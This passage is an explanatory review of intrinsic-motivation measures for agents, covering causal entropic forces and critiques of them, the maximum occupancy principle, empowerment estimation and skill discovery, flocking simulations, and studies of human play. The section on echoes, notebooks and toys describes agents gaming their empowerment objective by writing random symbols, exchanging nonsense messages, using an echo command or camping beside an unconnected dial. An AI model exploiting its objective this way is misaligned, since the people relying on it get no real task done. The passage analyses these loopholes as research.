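The walls of the particle's box don't make path entropy depend on position if they are elastic, as Kappen says they were in the simulation. A ball that bounces off an elastic wall ends up at the mirror image of the point it would otherwise have reached, with its motion reversed in the same way. As long as a path records speed as well as position, as it does in the 2013 definition, each random push still leads to its own path, so the wall doesn't reduce the variety of paths. Kappen agrees that absorbing walls, which remove any particle that touches them, could make path entropy depend on position. If the paths that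 run into a wall are dropped from the sum, the corridor scores are again 1, 1.5 and 2 bits, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls.

Wissner-Gross and Freer write that paths leaving the allowed region have probability zero. That is compatible with both kinds of wall, because paths can't cross an elastic wall either.

Treating time as continuous doesn't rescue the definition. As the steps get shorter, the noise in each one shrinks and the logarithm of its size falls without limit, so the path entropy diverges. The usual remedy is a relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference process that has the same noise but different predictable motion. If u is the difference between the two predictable motions, the relative entropy is

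K(x₀) = ½ ⟨ ∫ uᵀ ν⁻¹ u dt ⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over paths. This is finite and can depend on the starting state, so Kappen accepts that its gradient might supply the reported force. But the answer depends on the reference process, and the 2013 paper does not specify one. Two researchers who chose different references could calculate different forces for the same cart and pole.

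Kappen concedes that hidden variables may break his sum's requirement that the next observed state depend only on the present one. In the second version of the corridor, suppose an observer sees only a lamp that lights up when the walker is in the centre cell. Over the two steps, the entropy of the lamp's on-off sequence is 0.81 bits if the walker starts at an end and 1 bit if it starts in any other cell. The end cells now score lower, even though the noise is still uniform. Kappen thinks hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. He adds that Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention that their results need hidden variables.

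### Where the push might have come from

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. Kappen's argument shows that their definition cannot account for the particle and the pole as they describe them, but it doesn't show that they misreported the simulations. Their software may have calculated something slightly different from the formula.

A programmer tried to recreate Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle in a box from the letter and its supplement. The programmer describes the method as a loop that generates random walks from the present state, uses their end points to estimate how likely various future states are, and chooses the direction of the next move from that estimate. The attempt did not reproduce the result reliably, but this is weak evidence against the original because the programmer admits to an error that sent the particle the wrong way.

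The description is still interesting because uncertainty about end points differs from uncertainty about paths. If a particle starts against a wall, with the other walls out of reach, all its possible end points lie on one side. Uncertainty about its final position is then exactly one bit lower than in open space, even though the noise is uniform and the wall is elastic. A program that measured end points could therefore push the particle inward. It might also treat a hanging pole differently from an upright one, because the spread of a pole's possible positions after several steps depends on how it started.

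If the original program worked this way, the films could be accurate even though the published theory does not explain them. Deleting the paths that hit a wall would also move the particle to the centre, but it is harder to see how that would raise a pole that can turn freely. Wissner-Gross and Freer announced in 2013 that they would release their simulation software, and examining the original code would be the best way to decide between these explanations.

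### Priority and publicity

Enrique Canessa (2013), one of the critics who did not dispute the derivation, claims in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that he had published the main relations almost a decade earlier, in a 2004 model of moving particles that form an elastic body. He sets four of his equations beside four from the new paper, and they do resemble each other. In both sets, for example, the force is a temperature multiplied by the rate at which an entropy changes with position.

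However, much of that resemblance would appear in any theory that defines a force as the gradient of an entropy. Canessa assigns probabilities to the states a system can be in, while Wissner-Gross and Freer assign them to the paths it can follow over a fixed time. His equations have no time horizon, so his claim to priority is stronger for the form of the mathematics than for the idea of a force that depends on the future.

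Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis complained in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up, because real particles do not behave this way. The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defended the paper on this point. He replied that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed a different rule, and that the answer can reveal which features of a phenomenon are essential. He also thought this rule was reasonable to explore, since physicists already calculate the behaviour of light by adding up all its possible paths.

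According to Davis, whom Ball quotes on the disagreement, a physicist may admire one compact equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, but psychologists and AI researchers care very little about compactness. They want a theory that explains or computes more than existing ones do. The four simulations offered little by that standard, because other researchers had already used empowerment to balance poles.

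Ball withdrew part of his defence after watching a promotional video for Entropica, software that shared its name with Wissner-Gross's new company. The video claimed that the software could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so", and showed it commanding a fleet of ships. Ball wondered whether it had made real money or had only done well in a simple market simulation. He still found the paper itself modest. That is generous, because its last page suggests applications to gravity, black holes, the definition of wealth and the sophistication of whole ecosystems.

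Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) concluded that the models are descriptive rather than explanatory and provide no evidence that a causal entropic force exists, an assessment that has held up well.

### Groups that keep their options open

Later researchers have mostly applied the idea to groups, often in forms to which Kappen's argument does not apply. Richard Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, give every available future path the same probability, so path entropy depends only on the number of paths, which can differ from place to place. They also reinterpret the principle as a statement about an observer who is as uncertain as possible about what the agents will eventually do. The agents themselves need not try to maximize anything.

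Their simplest example has two doors. One leads to four further options and the other to only one, and nobody knows which is which. Each agent has a 4/5 chance of choosing the door with more options. Averaging over the two possible arrangements gives the distribution for a group. For eight agents, the chance that all choose the same door is about 17%, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. Each agent is still equally likely to choose either door, so the model predicts that agents will tend to choose the same door, but not which one.

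Mann and Garnett extend this to futures that branch at random, and derive a rule for an agent that chooses after others. In one version of the model, if A agents have chosen the first door and B the second, the next agent chooses the first with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). With three agents at one door and one at the other, the next agent has a two-thirds chance of joining the majority. The rule resembles Weber's law, according to which people and animals respond to proportions more than to absolute differences. If some branches can also be dead ends, the agents' tendency to stay together gets stronger. Mann and Garnett acknowledge that their framework has no clear way to describe a group whose members want different things.

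In other models, each agent explicitly looks ahead. In *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (2017), agents sample hypothetical paths to map the space around them and avoid overlaps with their neighbours' maps. Short chains of agents change into more complex patterns once the average distance between agents is about the size of a map.

The agents in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019) have a simple simulated retina and move to maximize the number of different views they expect to be able to reach. They end up moving together in ways that resemble animal groups, although they are not programmed to. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023) uses the entropy of paths through the states an agent would observe. Its agents align their movements, but the order breaks down with enough noise in how they turn or in how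 they predict one another. In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics* (2026), each agent assumes that the others will keep going straight and picks the action that opens up the greatest variety of views. An imagined future that ends early offers fewer views, so the agent is less likely to choose it.

These agents judge their futures by what they would see, which is only part of the state of the world, so they are closer to the systems with hidden variables that Kappen left open than to his particle and pole. The simulations are good evidence that a preference for varied futures can be enough to produce flocking.

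However, a group can organize itself without such a preference. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Mircea Andrecut (2025) simulated agents that do not look ahead. Each agent moves to a random empty neighbouring site on a square grid, and stays put while it is touching at least two others. The agents gather into long chains, and a connected cluster spans the grid once they occupy about 46% of the sites, compared with about 59% when they are placed at random and do not move.

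## Do the measures agree on which futures count as options?

Causal path entropy counts every future that might happen to an agent, whereas empowerment counts only those the agent can choose between. The two measures often agree, because an agent in the middle of a box or a maze has more of both kinds of future. They disagree when chance produces a variety of futures that the agent can't control.

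Suppose an agent has to enter one of two rooms and has four actions in each. In room A, every action leads at random to one of the same eight states. In room B, each action reliably leads to its own state. An agent that acts at random in room A is equally likely to end up in any of eight states, so its next state has an entropy of 3 bits. In room B there are only four such states, and the entropy is 2 bits. A causal entropic force with a horizon of one step would therefore push the agent toward room A. (Kappen's objection doesn't apply here, because it assumes noise of the same strength everywhere.)

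Empowerment is the entropy of the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In room A, the action has no effect on the next state, so all 3 bits of uncertainty remain and the agent's empowerment is 0. In room B, the action determines the next state, and the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore goes to room B.

Which room is better depends on which state the agent will need. It can reach any state in room B with certainty, while in room A its chance of reaching a particular state is at most one in eight. But room A is better if the needed state exists only there, because the agent could not reach it at all in room B.

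### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a measure that can favour either room, depending on its settings. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that agents try to fill the space of possible paths of actions and states as widely as they can. Under this principle, food is a means for an animal to keep moving around, not the goal of its movement as in the usual view of reward.

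At each step the agent earns

r = −α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that its policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. Unlikely actions and unlikely results earn more. On average, the reward for a step is

αH(a|s) + βH(s′|s,a)

so α is the weight on variety in what the agent does, and β is the weight on variety in what happens as a result. The agent maximizes the expected total over its whole future, with later steps counting for less according to a discount factor γ below 1.

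In either room, the agent does best to choose its four actions equally often, which gives an action entropy of 2 bits. The result of an action has an entropy of 3 bits in room A and 0 in room B. For a single step, the scores in bits are:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next state | 3 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 2 |
| Occupancy, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Occupancy, α = 1, β = 1 | 5 | 2 |
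| Occupancy, α = 1, β = −1 | −1 | 2 |

The principle strongly favours room A when the weights are equal, but ranks the rooms the same when β is zero, as in most of the experiments. This is because it then counts the available actions regardless of what they do. A panel of a hundred buttons that do nothing would give an agent up to 6.64 bits a step but zero empowerment.

A negative β favours room B. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues note in their preprint, first posted in 2022, that weights of 1 and −1 approximate empowerment, but they don't explore this case. Room A's score of −1 shows that this is only an approximation, since empowerment can't be negative.

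An occupancy agent does not always choose the option with the higher score. Its best policy is itself random:

π(a|s) ∝ exp{[βH(s′|s,a) + γ⟨V(s′)⟩]/α}

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and the angle brackets mean an average. Suppose an agent with equal weights stands at a door between the rooms and will have one step in whichever it enters. If there is no discount, it goes to room A eight times in nine and to room B once.

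Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only reasonable measure of occupancy. They assume that the gain from a path depends smoothly on its probability, is larger for less likely paths, and adds up from step to step. Two steps with probabilities p and q make a path with probability pq, so the gain C has to satisfy C(pq) = C(p) + C(q), and only a logarithm does. The proof establishes how to measure occupancy if gains add up, but not that animals or machines want to occupy anything. It also supports equal weights for choices and results, since the probability of a path depends on both. Setting β to zero makes no difference in a world without chance, but elsewhere it gives a different measure from the one they derive.

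### A reason to stay alive

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as a state that the agent can never leave and where its only action is to stay. The reward has no term for survival, but a dead agent receives no further reward because its action and the result are both certain and so have no entropy. A living agent with nine moves available at every step receives up to 3.17 bits per step. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total over its future is up to 317 bits.

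Hunger works through the same mechanism. The agent loses one unit of energy at each step and dies when it runs out, so food is valuable because it postpones death, the state with only one action. An agent with plenty of energy can wander. When its energy is low, most paths soon end in death unless they lead to food, so its best policy becomes almost deterministic.

This reason to survive depends on how the programmer describes death. If a dead agent could still choose among nine actions that did nothing, an agent with β at zero would score as well dead as alive. The dead agent's empowerment would still be zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a similar problem when they scored an agent by how closely its choices matched an even spread over its available actions. Every state, including death, offered the same best score, so the agent moved at random and soon died.

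A designer who uses the principle doesn't have to write a reward function, but still has to specify which states are fatal and which actions are available in the other states.

### Rooms, predators and poles

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran their main 2024 experiment in four connected rooms, each five cells by five with food in a corner. They compared the occupancy agent, which could store up to 100 units of energy, with an agent that walked at random and one rewarded for staying alive, with a tiny extra reward for reaching food. To vary the reward-seeking agent's behavior, they made it act at random 45% of the time, a rate at which it survived as long as the occupancy agent. It still spent most of its time near one food source. The random walker died before visiting much of the rooms. The occupancy agent entered all four rooms, and visited every cell unless the food provided very little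 energy.

They then made one of the rooms like room A, where every action moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a higher β spent more time there, while those with a γ closer to 1 spent less because they gave more weight to the danger of being unable to reach food.

In another simulation, a mouse had to collect food while a cat chased it. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. An occupancy-maximizing mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while one rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time. The occupancy-maximizing mouse usually fled from the cat, but took more risks when it was close to starving.

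The principle and causal entropic forces produce very different results on the cart and pole. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treated reaching either end of the track, or tilting the pole more than 36 degrees, as fatal. Their agent kept the pole swinging from side to side within these limits. An agent rewarded for survival held it nearly upright, as Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart had done. A simulated four-legged robot following the principle learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so. When its energy could run out, the robot went straight to a distant food source and wandered more freely afterwards.

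Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe one result as a basic form of altruism. An agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with β at 0, and nearly all the time with β at 1. But the agent valued the pet's movements only because they made the next state less predictable, so another source of randomness could have served the same purpose.

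### The case against empowerment

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues object that agents driven by empowerment find a few states with many options and stay near them, and they make the same objection to causal entropic approaches. Their empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead, went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source, and on the cart it kept the pole close to upright. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz had already reported in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (2023) that empowerment agents kept to a small set of states and actions.

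These comparisons favour the occupancy agent because they measure variety, which it maximizes. The empowerment agent also always moved to the neighbouring state with the highest score, a rule that makes behaviour predictable whatever the score measures. It planned only five steps ahead, while the occupancy agent's discount factor of 0.99 gives it an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also object that mutual information, unlike the reward for occupancy, does not add up over a path. Because the occupancy reward does, an agent can plan with the standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. To see why mutual information differs, suppose a coin lands and the agent then presses whichever of two buttons matches it. The actions and states share one bit over the whole sequence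 but nothing at each step, because the agent has no choice before the toss and its policy fixes its choice afterwards. This makes it difficult to maximize the mutual information of whole paths, but an agent can still treat the empowerment of each state it visits as a reward and add those up, as Ji and colleagues' agent does.

Adding rewards is also less novel than it may seem. When β is zero, the occupancy objective is the same as that of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, an established method, with every external reward set to zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their contribution is to show how behaviour that looks goal-directed can arise without a reward.

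### Three agents in one foraging grid

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compare the rival ideas in the same small world. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent tries to bring about the states it prefers while reducing its uncertainty about what it can't see. The agent scores each action by risk, which is how far the expected states depart from the preferred ones, and ambiguity, which is how uninformative its observations are likely to be. The total, G, is called expected free energy. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(−dG), so a larger d makes it favor the action with the lowest G more strongly.

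The world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. An agent can hold 30 units of energy, loses one at each step and gains 15 whenever it arrives at or stays on a source that has food. It dies at zero. A full source has a 20% chance of becoming empty at each step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source has food only when it stands there, so it has to track how likely each source is to be full. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also ran a version in which visits were meant to affect how quickly a source empties, but the probabilities they list for it are the same.

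The occupancy agent, with β at zero, moved between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and stood on a source 26% of the time. Its choices were varied when it had more than about 15 units of energy and more directed toward food when it had less. The empowerment agent went to one source and explored only the area around it. This result is weak evidence about empowerment as a measure, because the agent looked five steps ahead and the sources are eight steps apart. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that a ten-step horizon would take too much computation.

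The active inference agent's behaviour depended heavily on d. With d at 0.5, it explored widely but survived for only 539 steps on average. With d at 10, it survived for 4,883 steps but spent 99.8% of its time on a single source. The entropy of its position fell from about 3.9 bits to 1.0, where an even spread over the grid would give the maximum of 4.6.

The fairest comparison is at d = 0.8, where the active inference agent lived about as long as the occupancy agent and chose about as randomly. The active inference agent made only 3.8 trips per thousand steps and stood on food 41% of the time. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the occupancy agent combines exploration with survival, whereas active inference trades one for the other. For its lifespan, the occupancy agent covered more ground than any version of the active inference agent. But the active inference agents with a high d lived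 much longer, and a designer who cares mainly about survival would prefer one of them. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also expect active inference to produce broader exploration in worlds where the uncertainty isn't concentrated around two food sources.

They see it as an advantage that the occupancy principle needs no stated preferences and, in their tests, needed no tuning. In *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, Kiefer (2025) sees less of a difference between the occupancy principle and active inference. He argues that both maximize entropy under a constraint that keeps the agent alive, and that active inference mainly makes this constraint explicit, while the occupancy principle leaves it implicit.

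The grid experiment shows how much that constraint matters. Under active inference, the designer has to set a penalty for death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it at 100, although the preference against death they had already given the agent implies about 1,382. With the higher penalty, the agent survived far longer but used much less of the grid. With no penalty, agents with a low d ranked being nearly dead above being well fed. They chose 100 because it produced an agent that both survived and explored, so the results for active inference partly reflect a setting they picked by hand.

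## What do agents do when empowerment is their only drive?

The first agents driven by empowerment operated in worlds small enough to calculate empowerment exactly. In the mazes that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv studied, an agent that keeps moving to a cell with more options tends to end up in a central place. Ji and colleagues calculate that a pendulum has the most empowerment when it points straight up, where a small push decides which way it will fall. An agent that controls the hinge therefore has a reason to swing the pendulum up and keep it there.

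In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an agent in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft, where it could move around and change the blocks. Agents with different bodies built noticeably different structures. Salge and colleagues compare this to the ruins of Machu Picchu, which an explorer would recognize at once as human work because the stairs and doors fit a human body. Agents faced with hazards changed the world in ways that kept them alive and gave them access to more of it. The agent estimated its empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, so it sometimes arrived at different solutions to the same problem. Sampling was practical partly because the block world was deterministic.

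### Guessing the action from its result

The exact method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, is impractical in larger worlds. In the survival game Crafter, an agent receives 1,345 numbers at every step and has 17 actions, which make about two trillion ten-step sequences, far too many for the algorithm.

Measuring the influence of randomly chosen actions can greatly underestimate an agent's empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses at random, its actions and the resulting states share only about 0.08 bits of information, because it rarely picks the exceptional action. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can reliably reach either state.

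Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende proposed a way around the problem in 2015. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so one can ask how well the result reveals the action:

I(A;Y|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|Y,s)

The agent chooses its own distribution of actions, so the first term is easy to calculate. The second depends on p(a|y,s), the true probability of each action given the result, which is usually unknown. Mohamed and Rezende therefore train a neural network, called a decoder, to guess the action from the result. If q(a|y,s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the action, then

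I(A;Y|s) ≥ average of log₂ [q(a|y,s) / p(a|s)]

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the proof. The mutual information is the average of log₂ [p(a|y,s) / p(a|s)], and inserting q splits this into two parts:

log₂ [q(a|y,s) / p(a|s)] + log₂ [p(a|y,s) / q(a|y,s)]

The average of the second part is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the decoder's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the decoder is exactly right. Leaving it out can therefore make the estimate too low, but not too high. The resulting estimate is called a variational lower bound.

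The switch from the earlier example goes the wrong way 10% of the time and gives its user 0.53 bits of empowerment. Suppose the user tries left and right equally often, and a decoder guesses which one the user tried from the switch's final position alone. A decoder that is 90% confident in the direction the switch went gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, when it is right and loses 2.32 bits when it is wrong. Its average is 0.53 bits, the true value. A decoder that is 99% confident averages only 0.32 bits because it loses 5.64 bits on each mistake, and one that is 70% confident averages 0.36 bits.

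The same quantity can serve as a reward. After the agent acts, the decoder assigns probabilities to the actions it could have taken, and the agent gets a larger reward when the true action has a higher probability. Training alternates between improving the decoder and changing the agent's behaviour so that its actions are easier to tell apart. Ji and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure never reduces the mutual information if the decoder is perfect in every round, but they acknowledge that real neural networks don't meet this condition.

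In later methods, the decoder guesses a skill, which is a policy that can respond to events as they happen. In Variational Intrinsic Control, by Karol Gregor, Rezende and Daan Wierstra, the agent draws a skill at random, follows it to the end, and earns a reward if the decoder can identify the skill from where the agent finishes. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") applies the test to every state along the way. As Belikov explains, it also rewards varied actions within each skill, so that the skills differ in where they take the agent and not just in its movements. With eight equally likely skills, the agent earns 3 bits if the decoder always guesses correctly.

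These methods discover skills, but they don't by themselves lead an agent to a place with many options. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. One who maximizes effective empowerment takes a different trail down each time, so her destination reveals her choice.

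### Crafter, a ball and three cubes

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues introduce Skills Estimate Empowerment, a method that trains one policy to gather options and another to carry out skills. In each episode, the gathering policy acts for the first 100 steps. The skill policy then carries out a randomly chosen skill for the remaining 300 steps in the robot worlds, or for up to 900 in Crafter. The better the decoder can tell apart the skills that start from a state, the more reward the gathering policy receives for being in that state.

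Crafter lists 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. Ji and colleagues' agents completed seven or eight per episode without being rewarded for them. The best earlier result they cite for an agent without external rewards is about 5.5. They say the amount of training was the same, but they give their own as one billion steps in the text and two billion in the table of settings. In one episode, the gathering policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a tree, built a furnace or defeated an enemy, depending on which skill it used. Early in training, some agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues call building a house. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft complex things.

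This is the best evidence so far for the design claim in a large world, but empowerment accounts for only part of the result. The achievement count includes the long skill phase, when the agent uses its options instead of gathering them. The designers also measured empowerment over the inventory, and many of Crafter's achievements are for obtaining or making inventory items.

To encourage exploration, Ji and colleagues left out one part of the skill reward for the first 30% of training and then phased it in. Agents completed the most achievements, more than nine, when that part was left out throughout, but the reward then no longer gave a lower bound on empowerment. They completed far fewer when it was included from the start.

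In the robot worlds, the agents' behaviour depended heavily on what counted as a result. A simulated four-legged "ant" shared an arena with a ball. When all 42 measured variables counted, the ant walked to the centre of the arena and used its skills to move outward in different directions. It walked to the ball instead when only the ball's position counted, and used its skills to kick the ball in different directions. In another world, a robot gripper moved behind three cubes and waited, then used its skills to knock them about.

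Mohamed and Rezende's method and the later LatentGCE both did badly in these robot environments. When all the ant's variables counted toward empowerment, agents trained by either method barely moved. Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions, which makes the comparison less certain.

### Pendulums and flocks

When agents share a world, each has to account for the others' influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats the actions others might take as noise in each agent's own channel. The program adjusts each agent's distribution over possible actions in turn, until no agent could increase its empowerment by changing only its own distribution. Each agent then chooses its next move as if the others would do nothing. To make this practical, Shah and colleagues approximate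 the effects of actions as small and proportional to the force applied.

Their simplest world has two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent turns its own hinge and senses only its own angle. When one agent is much stronger, it tends to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon restrains the weaker one. When they are about equally strong, both can end up upright with high empowerment, though generally less than when one dominates. If both are too weak, neither swings upright.

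Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand agent maximize the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum reached the upright position in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone, and it needed less strength when its helper was stronger. An agent that maximizes empowerment can therefore dominate or help another, depending on whose empowerment it maximizes.

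A larger simulation contains 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. If nothing else acts on them, they all end up heading the same way, and their average empowerment falls because each has less control over its own direction. When each agent also steers to maximize its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams that travel in opposite directions. In a third version, 99 agents maximize the empowerment of a single leader, and they line up with each other while the leader moves against their direction of travel.

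The agents in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* valued a variety of views, not control over their own heading, and they moved together. Knowing that agents have a drive toward options isn't enough to predict whether a group will stay together.

### Echoes, notebooks and toys

Empowerment counts any influence an agent has on its own sensors, even if nothing else is affected. Most computers have an echo command, which prints back whatever the user types. An agent that can type any of the 209 billion eight-letter strings and read it back on the screen has 37.6 bits of empowerment. In the ten-by-ten maze, an agent that could reach every cell would have only 6.64 bits. A mirror can similarly give empowerment to a robot with a camera, because it lets the robot see every pose it adopts.

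Belikov describes similar cases. An agent with a notebook can earn the highest possible reward by writing random symbols in it. Two agents that always reply predictably to each other's messages can do the same by exchanging nonsense. With 1,024 possible messages, each has 10 bits of influence over what it hears next.

An agent may also stay beside one controllable object, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". A dial with a thousand settings that the agent can select directly offers 9.97 bits of empowerment, compared with 7.79 for ten steps in an open field. The agent will prefer the dial even if the dial isn't connected to anything. This preference follows from the definition of empowerment, so a better estimate wouldn't remove it. Ji and colleagues' gripper also camped beside its cubes, but they counted this as a success because they measured how close the gripper came to the cubes.

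A further problem in continuous worlds is that an agent can convey unlimited information through tiny movements if the decoder can measure positions with unlimited precision. Belikov imagines an agent at the centre of a circle, with a skill for each direction. It can make every skill recognizable by taking a tiny step in the right direction, without exploring the rest of the circle.

To fix this, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the positions given to the decoder. Suppose an agent's movements along a line follow a bell curve. If that curve is as wide as the noise, the movements carry half a bit of information, and if it is twenty times as wide, they carry about 4.3 bits, so the agent gains by making larger movements. Ji and colleagues also restrict the decoder to a simple rule based on the difference between the starting state and the later one. In the ball world, agents with this decoder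 moved the ball through 539 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 280 for agents with a more flexible decoder. In the version where all the ant's variables counted, agents with the flexible decoder explored less, even though their estimated empowerment was higher.

Neither remedy stops an agent from using an echo command, whose output is perfectly clear and changes completely with the input. Restricting which variables count toward empowerment does stop it, as long as the designer knows in advance which ones are worthless. Belikov proposes limiting an agent's energy, so that it has to leave its toy to find food, and adding other agents that compete for the toy or interfere with its use. He has not tested these ideas, and he points out that agents might divide the toys among themselves. The need for food may not produce much exploration either. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's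 grid, a short-sighted empowerment agent stayed near one food source.

### Skills that miss the reward

Even without such loopholes, skills discovered this way may not suit the task a designer has in mind. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that skills that maximize mutual information are not optimal for every possible reward.

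In a small example, an agent can always reach valley A or valley B. It can also try to climb to hilltop C by either of two paths. Each path succeeds 80% of the time, but a slip on the left path lands the agent in A and a slip on the right path lands it in B. Going to A, going to B and taking the right path together give the agent 1.34 bits of empowerment. Adding the left path doesn't increase this, so a method that maximizes empowerment gains nothing by learning it once it has found the other three skills. But if a designer then gives 1 point for reaching C, half a point for A and nothing for B, the left path earns 0.9 points on average, while the best of the three known skills earns 0.8.

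In general, the most informative set never needs more skills than there are states, but many more behaviours than that can each be best for some reward. The theorem therefore rules out an ambitious form of the design claim, that an agent can learn a set of skills without a task and later pick the best possible one for any task. The skills may still be useful. The agent in the example loses only a tenth of a point, and it could learn the left path once it knew the reward. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine also proved that, under a particular assumption about how the agent adapts, the average behaviour of the skills is the best place to start learning if the reward may be the worst possible one.

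The theorem is about skills, but an agent that maximizes potential empowerment also chooses which state to wait in for a task. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that, in worlds with a finite number of states, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to an unknown reward. They assume that the reward is no more likely to favour one state than another. Without that assumption, a state with high empowerment may give no advantage. If every likely task involves food, for example, the dial's thousand settings don't help. In continuous worlds, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still offer almost no ability to adapt.

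Real tasks favour some states over others, so the benefit of empowerment has to be tested case by case. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested agents that received a reward for reaching a goal plus a bonus based on empowerment. In a world of three connected rooms, these agents needed about 670,000 steps on average to master the task, compared with 6.7 million without a bonus and 330,000 with a bonus for curiosity. In a corridor with a hidden key, the agents with the empowerment bonus learned fastest, needing 210,000 steps compared with 250,000 and 280,000 for the other two groups. A third world showed no clear difference.

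In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that effective empowerment also correlated strongly with language model agents' average performance in text games, on websites and in tasks with software tools. The correlation suggests that capable agents have more influence over what happens. But these agents had instructions to reach particular goals, so the result does not show whether an agent driven only by empowerment would do well at the tasks.

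## Do people and animals behave as if they maximized empowerment?

In their Behavioural Empowerment Hypothesis, Salge, Glackin and Polani propose that evolution has shaped living things so that, "in absence of specific goals", they act as if they were trying to maximize their empowerment.

The argument that animals evolved a drive for empowerment starts from pain. An animal that touches fire pulls away because it feels pain, without working out its risk of death. Pain is a stand-in for danger that the animal can detect by itself. Because natural selection gives sparse feedback, a general stand-in for being well prepared would be valuable too. It might have evolved to solve one problem and persisted because it helped with others. It would also keep working as a species' body changed, because any set of limbs and sensors has a channel capacity. The argument explains why such a drive would be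 useful, but many narrower preferences, such as for safety, food and company, could have the same benefits.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because it applies only to organisms without specific goals. If a fox follows a rabbit into a dead end, a defender of the hypothesis can say that the fox had a goal, and could explain almost any failure this way. Researchers therefore need situations in which people have nothing in particular to achieve, and they have mostly used games. Games are not an ideal test either, because Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a way to pick out good situations once an agent knows how its surroundings work, whereas the studies mostly examine how people explore unfamiliar surroundings.

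### A game of combining elements

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study, and analysed about 4.7 million moves by 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2 online. A player starts with earth, fire, water and air, and combines two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. The game offers no external reward, and the average player tried 158 combinations.

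Brändle and colleagues measured an element's empowerment by the number of different elements it can help make. "Human" can help make 83 and "alien" only one, a UFO. A player therefore gains more empowerment by combining life with clay to make a human than by combining life with space to make an alien. This measure is simpler than a channel capacity, and it includes combinations with elements the player may not have yet.

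Players don't know the rules in advance, so Brändle and colleagues trained two neural networks to imitate their guesses, using the meanings of words and part of the game's rules. One network estimated the chance that a pair would work, and the other estimated what it would make. The empowerment score of a pair was

P(success) × Σ P(element | pair) × (number of elements it can help to make)

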